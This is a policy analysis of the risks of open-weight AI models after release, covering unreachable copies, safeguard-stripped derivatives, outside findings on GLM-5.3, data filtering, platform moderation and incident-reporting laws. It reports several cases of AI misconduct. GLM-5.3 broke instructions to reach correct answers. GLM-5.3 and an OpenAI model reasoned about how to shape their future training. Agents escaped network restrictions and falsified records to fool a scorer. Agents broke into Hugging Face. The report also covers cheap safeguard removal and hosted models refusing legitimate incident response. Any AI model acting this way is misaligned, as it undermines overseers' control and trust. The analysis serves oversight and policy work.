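When a bank finds a dangerous bug in its phone app, it sends a new version to the app stores, and most phones install it automatically. The bank can see how many customers still have the old version and can block that version from its servers. Suppose instead that the fault is in the payment model, and its developer has published the weights.

The developer has no way to send an update to people who have downloaded the weights. The weights are a data file that other programs load, so they can't check for updates themselves. Some people download a model again whenever they start it on a new machine, and they might get a new version if the developer replaces the files on the same download page. Everyone else keeps the old version until they decide to replace it.

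The developer also can't see who has the model or what they do with it, and download counts are a poor substitute. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of altered open-weight models, notes that one person may download the same model many times, while a cloud company may download it once and serve any number of customers. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads on 6 September 2026, nine days after Z.ai released the weights. Z.ai couldn't tell from that figure how many people were using the model or whether any of them had been harmed.

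Nobody is obliged to upgrade. Z.ai published GLM-5.2, the previous version, under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change the model with almost no conditions. A developer could write a stricter licence, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms are easy to enforce. They cite Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited it. Even careful users may delay upgrading until they have tested their products with the new version.

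A model's faults carry over to the versions other people make from it. By 6 September, GLM-5.3's page already listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which are compressed to run on cheaper hardware. These are separate files, so if Z.ai corrected GLM-5.3, the makers of all 40 would have to start again from the corrected weights, and their users would then have to switch. Some makers will have moved on to other projects, and others may have built on a derivative without knowing much about the original.

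A security update for an app usually protects the person who installs it, which gives them a reason to do so. Someone who uses a model to write fraudulent messages has no such reason, because its weak safeguards don't harm them and a corrected version would be less useful for fraud. A correction protects only people who adopt it or whose host adopts it for them, and those most likely to do damage have the least reason to adopt it.

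### Reach

The reach of a response is the share of harm it can still prevent, which can be very different from the share of users who receive a fix.

In an invented example, the open-weight payment model sends some payments early and helps criminals write convincing fake invoices. The developer publishes a new version that completely corrects both faults. Hosts that cooperate with the developer account for 70% of ordinary use, and they install the new version at once. Criminals mostly run their own copies instead, because those hosts can see what they ask for.

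| Where the model runs (invented figures) | Gets the fix? | Share of ordinary use | Share of deliberate fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hosts | Yes | 70% | 10% |
| Private copies whose owners upgrade | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| Private copies whose owners don't upgrade | No | 20% | 90% |
| Total that gets the fix | | 80% | 10% |

If the model was making 15,000 early payments a day, spread evenly over ordinary use, the fix prevents 12,000 of them, a reach of 80%. For fraud, its reach is at most 10%, and it falls to 5% if half of the criminals on cooperating hosts respond by downloading an old copy.

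The share of total harm the fix prevents depends on how much harm each fault causes. If early payments and fraud cause equal harm, the fix prevents 45% of the total. If fraud causes 90% of the harm, the fix prevents only 17%. In both cases, the developer could truthfully announce that four-fifths of ordinary use now ran on the corrected version.

A fix that works only some of the time prevents even less of the harm. To calculate how much, the developer would multiply each user group's share of the harm by the proportion of the group that gets the fix and by how often the fix works, then add up the results. For a real open-weight model, the developer would have to guess most of these numbers because it can't see the private copies.

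### How often people remove the safeguards

Some people make derivatives specifically to remove a model's safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* covered 8,608 model pages on Hugging Face whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that the safeguards had been removed. In a test of selected models with unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and crime, the unmodified models complied with 18.8% of requests and the modified ones with an average of 74.1%.

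Smaller models were no harder to alter, and some with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) complied as readily as others with 70 billion. More than half of the altered models came in a format designed for home computers. But a model that complies may not give a correct or useful answer, so the rise from 18.8% to 74.1% is better evidence about the safeguards than about the resulting danger.

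The count of 8,608 is also rough. The search terms included "roleplay", so it probably includes some models that people had adapted for fiction without removing many safeguards. It would have missed any altered model whose maker didn't advertise the change. The top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so a platform could cut off much of the supply by removing derivatives from a small number of accounts. This wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

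Newer figures are less complete than the 2025 count. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, put the number of text models without safeguards in the thousands. Neither paper repeated the 2025 count, so these figures don't show how fast the number is growing.

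Removing safeguards is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that in 2024 spent under $200 to strip most of them from a model with 70 billion parameters. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which is more than ten times as large. Only one person has to pay this, because that person can share the modified model with everyone else.

Some people have legitimate reasons for wanting fewer refusals. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards kept leading US models from helping. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A correction that made every copy of GLM-5.2 refuse such requests would have hindered Hugging Face in investigating an attack on itself.

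### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

According to Baptista and Chen's report for Reuters, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training to refuse is in the weights. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release.

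On 17 September, CAISI, the US government's testing body, published an assessment that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's own tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison is partly between two kinds of release, because Claude has classifiers around it and a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has none unless its owner adds them.

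Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted in April. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second set of tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, Mythos Preview 6%, and GLM-5.2 never.

Anthropic sells a competing model and had withheld a similar one, so it had an interest in presenting Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But other testers also found the model willing to attempt simulated attacks and able to complete some of them. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gave it 13 attacks with several stages each. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none and completed three at least once. Irregular had never recorded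 a better result for an open-weight model.

When its weights came out, GLM-5.3 roughly matched a closed model from four months earlier. That fits AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found in July that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore could not keep its cyber abilities from the public for long, but it did give defenders some time. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

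Two later findings were about what GLM-5.3 tends to do rather than what it can do. In one of Irregular's tests, the instructions prohibited the model from writing out code it remembered from training. It repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. Irregular advised organisations to check how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

The other finding came from Apollo Research on 15 October. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts of ordinary tests, the model occasionally thought about how its actions might affect later training, even though nothing in the tests had mentioned training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future.

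The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals and act on them later. They found this reasoning only occasionally, and they don't claim that GLM-5.3 is hiding anything.

*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes similar reasoning in a model OpenAI had not released. In some cases the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, or asked for its output to be left out of training. OpenAI has the training records and the only copies of the model, so it can look for where the reasoning began and change the training. Højmark and Newman studied GLM-5.3 from outside, after it was finished, and could only guess that the habit grew out of the model's attempts to work out what would earn it rewards. They urge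 any developer that sees such reasoning during training to disclose it.

### What Z.ai could still do

Z.ai took all of its known precautions before the weights were downloaded. News coverage of Anthropic's report doesn't mention a reply from Z.ai, though the company may have replied elsewhere or changed its own hosted service without announcing it.

A corrected version of GLM-5.3 would help more with some of these findings than with others. Companies that use the model to write software want it to follow instructions, so many would probably install a version that did so more reliably. Many users who had heard about the model's reasoning about training would probably install a fix for that too. A version with stronger refusals would not stop a criminal who already had the original and $1,200, or who could download an altered copy, and neither would taking down the official page.

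The lack of known attacks is some evidence that the release did less harm than Anthropic feared. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model and thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. However, five and a half weeks is a short time, and an attacker's private copy leaves no records with Z.ai or any host. A victim might also find the damage without learning which model helped cause it.

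### Filtering the training data

A correction made before release is in every copy, including the ones that criminals download. Its effect depends on how much it changes the model and how easily people can undo it.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had scored 33%. The filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5-percentage-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

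K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This may explain why the filtering had a limited effect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites evidence that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Filtering the later training data can limit new skills, but it doesn't remove what the base has already learned. The model scored 90.5% when its training included the material that was filtered out, so someone with similar data and enough computing power might be able to make up much of the difference.

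Filtering pretraining data works better for some subjects than for others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that removing biology texts relevant to weapons has greatly reduced what models know about the subject. Removing a whole field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, but removing narrower scientific topics or examples of a general tendency, such as toxic language, does not. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective. In another experiment, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

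It is still unclear whether filtering can remove dangerous hacking skills without also removing defensive ones, because the two overlap heavily. Moonshot's filtering left most of the hacking ability in place, so its result does not answer the question.

### Testing altered versions

A developer can also test before release how dangerous its model would be if someone modified it to cause harm. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests, which included fine-tuning the model to carry out malicious tasks. It concluded that even after this fine-tuning, gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and it published the weights.

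This is a much better test for an open-weight model than checking how often the original refuses. OpenAI had already examined something like the hundreds of altered versions that people made within months, which Özcan and colleagues counted. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable tests.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's standard was a moving target, which it set and applied without outside oversight. Each release adds to the models available for the next comparison. If, for illustration, every new model could be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, the limit would be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases. The comparison still has some merit, because withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can already download an equally dangerous one.

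The test also depends on how well the developer imitates what others will do later. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its score on one test of exploiting flaws. Anyone who had tested GLM-5.2 with only a little extra training would have underestimated what its published weights could become. Few people have Z.ai's skills and computing power, so developers have to decide whether to plan for a hobbyist with $1,200 or for another AI company.

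### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers are also trying to train models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. Some methods are meant to make the model resist harmful changes, and others to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Özcan and colleagues report that critics have found these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail when people try to get around them, but think it is too early to dismiss the approach.

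No tamper-resistance method can be permanent, because people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* therefore sets the more modest aim of making this too burdensome for most people. A method that raised the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards from $1,200 to $120,000 would deter nearly every individual. It would not stop a government or a large criminal group, and if one of them published its altered copy, everyone else could use it for free. Tamper resistance therefore needs to hold against the most determined person or group willing to share an altered copy.

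### Releasing in stages

Staged release has an advantage over the other methods because the developer can still change its mind. Maier reported that Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. But during the two-week delay to GLM-5.3, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking skill, the delay was less useful than it seemed.

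The delay was also short compared with the time outsiders needed. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, Anthropic after 32 and Apollo after 48. Irregular's results appeared in the press after 63 days. The researchers must have found the problems somewhat earlier, and the security partners to which Z.ai gave early access may have found some of them without announcing it. But nobody outside the company had published these findings before the weights came out, when a change by Z.ai would still have reached every copy.

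A longer wait would not be enough if testers could use the model only over the internet. They could study its reasoning and how often it refuses, but they would need the weights to find out how cheaply someone could remove its safeguards. Before publishing the weights, a developer would have to give trusted testers a secure copy or alter the model in its own tests, as OpenAI did.

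## What can model-hosting platforms and cloud providers do?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, hosts control much of what happens next. A platform that stores the files can stop handing out new copies, but it can't see what people do with copies they already have. A company that runs the model for customers can block individual dangerous requests or answers, but only on its own service.

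Hugging Face acts as both a model-hosting platform and a cloud provider. It stores more than 3 million models, according to NVIDIA, the chip maker that agreed in September 2026 to buy it. It also offers access to more than 45,000 models that other companies run and rents out machines on which customers can run models themselves.

### What each kind of host can do

| Action | Who can take it | What it leaves untouched |
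|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Storage platform | People who ignore it, and software that fetches the files without showing anyone the page |
| Lower place in search results | Storage platform | Anyone with a direct link |
| Gated download, which requires users to accept conditions or get approval | Storage platform | People who lie, and copies that approved users pass on |
| Removing the model or suspending the account | Storage platform | Copies already downloaded, other sites and new accounts |
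| Matching re-uploads against removed files | Storage platform | Altered versions, unless the platform can trace where they came from |
| Filtering requests and answers | Company running the model | Anyone who runs a private copy |
| Refusing service | Company running the model, or renting out the machines | People with their own hardware or another supplier |

Some of these measures depend on the uploader's honesty. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag for violent or sexual content, which goes in the model's description. An uploader who wants to attract criminals might use such a tag to advertise the model.

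The eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that the platform scans model files for malicious code and lets users see the results before they download a model. The scan doesn't test what the model can generate, so a model that writes viruses on request can pass it.

A platform can recognise a re-upload by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash, as does compressing the model to run on a home computer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminals' use of models without safeguards, instead identified such models by tracing how they were related through fine-tuning, merging and compression. A platform could find renamed derivatives this way, but it would still have to test them, because a model's ancestry doesn't show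 whether someone has removed its safeguards.

Companies that run models have more control, but not all of them use it to make models safer. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), a start-up called Abliteration AI weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and sells access to the result for offensive hacking and security testing. It doesn't offer the altered weights for download, so it can cut off any or all of its customers. This makes the product easier to stop than a modified model that anyone can download.

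A cloud company that offers a model in its own catalogue can do the same. One that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer has loaded, so it would need a complaint or an inspection before it could refuse service.

### The removal of October 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had stripped of safeguards and marketed for offensive cyber operations. About five weeks later, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that similar models were still available. The same uploader offered another GLM-5.3 version without safeguards, which users could download after accepting conditions, and claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader described a third version as built for offensive cybersecurity and said it had produced working ransomware in tests. These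 are marketing claims, so they are better evidence of the models' intended use than of their performance.

Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. Its content policy offers a partial explanation. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, the policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or access them without permission, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". A model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for attacks, so Hugging Face could apply this policy consistently while removing a model marketed for hacking and keeping one marketed only as unrestricted.

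An uploader can easily get around that distinction by deleting "offensive cyber" from a model's name and publishing the same weights again. The distinction also doesn't explain why the model advertised for ransomware stayed up, since its description seems to break the rule as clearly as the model Hugging Face removed.

Hugging Face may not have reviewed it. The platform relies partly on complaints, and its *Moderation* guide says that reporting a model opens a public discussion about it. In July 2025, the company removed some models that make sexual deepfakes after a journalist sent it links, but it left others up, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had also removed models that imitated Xi singing while keeping similar ones of Joe Biden. The October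 removal fits this pattern of uneven enforcement, although nobody outside the company knows what prompted it.

There are so many altered models that reviewing each one is difficult. In July, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the number of models altered by one common method had grown from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000. ThreatDown, a security company, found that a similar group of 6,000 models was downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. Many of these models are small and poor at hacking, so Hugging Face could start by requiring approval to download derivatives of the few most capable models, such as GLM-5.3.

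Hugging Face wouldn't need a new policy to act. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* dates the current version to 10 April 2025 and records no change up to 21 October 2026, so the October removal took place under the existing rules. Those rules also let the company moderate other kinds of content as AI advances, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*.

GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, already hosts security research that is useful for both attack and defence, and restricts it only in rare cases. It keeps restrictions temporary where it can, doesn't try to remove every copy, and allows appeals. This approach suits code that exploits a flaw, because the code becomes less dangerous once people repair the flaw. A model that can find new flaws doesn't become less dangerous in the same way, so a temporary restriction would be less useful.

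### The sale to NVIDIA

NVIDIA announced on 3 September that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). NVIDIA promised that the platform would continue to support open-weight models "from every model builder", and said its resources could help improve safety and model evaluation. The announcement set no rule for models without safeguards.

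NVIDIA has more money than Hugging Face to spend on testing and moderation. It also has reasons to keep the platform permissive, because it sells the chips people use to run these models and is the largest contributor of open models to the site. The removal in early October came after the announcement, but a single unexplained decision is little evidence of how NVIDIA will run the platform.

### Do copies survive a removal?

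Hugging Face faced an early version of this problem in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. Kilcher's bots then posted about 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but at first kept the model available. He wrote in a comment on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, that the page had to carry clear warnings and that the company had disabled the tool for trying the model in a browser.

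That compromise didn't last. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, recounts that Hugging Face rushed out a feature to restrict downloads and soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Disabling access didn't delete those copies, and some very probably survived.

Models removed from one platform can survive as copies on another. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short notice period before removing their uploads. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai users organised an archive and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. A notice period is fair to legitimate users, but it also gives others time to copy the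 models.

Some archives now prepare for removals by having volunteers share models over BitTorrent. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that rewards people for sharing models that have few remaining copies. On 30 November the archive listed 33 models, 23 of them with their refusals removed. All the original pages were still available on Hugging Face the next day.

Pirate Face, a larger project, advertises copies "that can never be taken down", but it depends on volunteers to keep sharing them. Its front page has listed a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model with only one source apart from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed the model and that volunteer stopped sharing it, the link would stop working, although private copies could still exist. Removal is therefore likely to work better against large, unpopular models than against small, popular ones.

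### Would a legal ban work?

A government could require hosts to remove a model. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) supports this for models that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considers a general ban on open-weight models "a terrible idea", but he argues that a safety review has little force if a developer can publish a model that fails it.

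MacCarthy argues that a ban could be enforced because people get these models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on clouds owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. A ban would push dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies. Some criminals would still get them, but MacCarthy points out that governments don't abandon laws against guns or copyright infringement because some people break them.

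The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, replies that people share published weights around the world within minutes. On this view, a US ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway. The largest models take longer to download, about 1 hour and 40 minutes for the 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model at one gigabit per second, but a regulator is unlikely to act even within two hours.

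MacCarthy is right that the law can reach hosts, but he overstates how much criminals need them. People can get weights through BitTorrent and run smaller models at home. The largest models are harder to run without a cloud, and MacCarthy accepts that foreign clouds are a serious gap. He hopes cooperation with China could close it.

The effect of a ban would depend largely on who does the harm. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering altered models to everyone is a different matter. Removing models from the main platforms could prevent much of the harm if most of it comes from people with little skill who use whatever model is easiest to find, but would mostly inconvenience other people if it comes from a few capable groups.

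Those other people include many start-ups. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed possible US restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. Suhail Doshi, who founded the association that represents them, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". This is a stronger objection to banning all Chinese models than to MacCarthy's proposal, which would let companies switch to any model that had passed.

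### The defensive case for open weights

Hugging Face itself was among the lawful users who needed an open-weight model. After the July 2026 break-in, its staff wanted AI to help reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried leading hosted models, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

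The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers. The model helped them work out the order of events, identify which passwords and access keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours instead of days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models had let Hugging Face work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, went further, arguing that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models will do. Hugging Face itself advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack, but said the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

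The case is good evidence against banning models like GLM-5.2, but weaker evidence for keeping models without safeguards on the platform. According to noze, Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 published by NVIDIA, not one altered to remove its refusals, so taking down every altered model would not have affected its investigation. Other defenders may need altered models, since GLM-5.2 could also refuse some legitimate work. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, 何 (2026) reports that Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws, while Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks.

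Z.ai also promotes its models as tools for defence. According to Axios, the company claimed in August that the models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it, so these figures show how useful the models could be to defenders but don't measure how many attacks they prevented.

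Providers of hosted models could meet part of the same need by giving vetted defenders fuller use of their models. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that does this, but only after the break-in. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, this might have prevented the refusals. But it would still have had to send the evidence to an outside company, in this case the one whose agents had attacked it.

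## What must be reported, and who can order a withdrawal or recall?

Hugging Face chose which altered models to remove, and OpenAI chose when to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Governments have begun to limit this freedom. The European Union's AI Act and laws in three US states require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. The AI Act also lets an authority ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model.

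The state laws are *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53; State of California, 2025), the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315; Illinois General Assembly). They apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a model may qualify because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons.

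| Law | Does the reporting duty cover internal models? | Deadline for reporting an incident | Power to withdraw or recall a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear before a model reaches the market | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes, through a request to the developer |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
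| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No duty; developers may offer early access | None | None |

### What counts as an incident?

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of four events:

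- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to draw out the behaviour.

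A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are high. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian systems are not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so only the fourth kind of event could apply to them. Stealing a frontier model's weights would not count as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt or a catastrophic risk became real, although Bengio and colleagues consider stolen weights about as risky as published ones.

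The EU's definition is broader. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of money.

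The sexualised images that Grok made of real people could therefore qualify in the EU as a breach of fundamental rights, but they would be hard to fit into the states' definition. If the payment model from earlier paid out money too soon and several firms collapsed as a result, that could count as serious harm to property in the EU. In California, the losses would have to exceed $1 billion, and the payments would have to amount to something like theft.

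### Does a bad test result have to be reported?

A bad test result is usually not an incident under any of these laws. The EU's definition requires real-world consequences, and the payment model's 3 early payments in 200 simulated runs harmed nobody. The states' fourth category doesn't require harm, but it excludes tests designed to produce the behaviour. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks would not qualify, because AISI built the simulation to see whether the model would overstep, and because the model attacked outside projects instead of trying to deceive OpenAI.

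GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case because OpenAI said the model was highly deceptive but published no details. OpenAI would not have had to report deception in a test designed to detect it. It might have had to report the behaviour if the model misled staff about its work to escape monitoring during ordinary internal use, and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Excluding these tests makes sense because developers run them to find bad behaviour, and a company that had to file an incident report each time it succeeded might look less hard. But the exclusion's boundary is unclear. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure hacking ability, and the agents got past its network restrictions and falsified some of their records to fool the scorer. A regulator could argue that the agents deceived the developer and that the exclusion doesn't apply because the test wasn't designed to elicit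 deception. OpenAI could reply that breaking through a restriction isn't deception and that fooling a scorer doesn't show a catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques", so the text alone doesn't settle the matter.

When a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) releases a new frontier model, all three states also require it to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

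This duty applies before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model. If a developer finds a dangerous ability a month after launch and doesn't substantially modify the model, the state laws don't require a new public report. If the finding had been part of the developer's risk assessment before launch, it would have gone into the launch documents. This duty therefore requires less disclosure after release, when more people are using the model.

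### Are internal models covered?

The state laws clearly cover models that the public can't use. A "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a frontier model, and the official incident report form must cover whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's internal research model could therefore have been the subject of a report if its training used enough computing power and the breach met the definition of an incident.

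Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. In California, the developer can specify a different reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois officials must agree to it. These summaries may include test results that never lead to an incident.

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from their public records laws, so the public won't see them. The states will instead publish annual reports with anonymised information about incidents, due from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but other developers could wait a year or more to learn of an incident they might have prevented in their own tests.

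Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled substantially on California's and New York's. The law goes further in checking what companies say by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors can see unredacted versions of published documents, and a developer can't make their pay depend on the result. The auditors check whether the developer followed the rules on safety plans and disclosures, which is different from testing whether its models are safe.

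The EU's position on internal models is less clear. Article 3 excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, an incident involving a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release would fall outside the duties for general-purpose models. But the Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Developers must also assess risks that arise during development.

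A regulator could reconcile these passages by applying the duty to models that are on the market or on their way there, including incidents during their development. This reading would still exclude a prototype that never leaves research. That exclusion may have mattered less in the Hugging Face case, because the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

### How quickly must a developer report?

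*Article 55* of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act itself sets no deadline in days for these models. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

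The deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following this code or by other means. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline for other incidents can be as long as 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

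This sequence lets a company report early and correct mistakes later, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. A full report includes the cause of the incident and the model's role in it, which a developer may not understand within five days.

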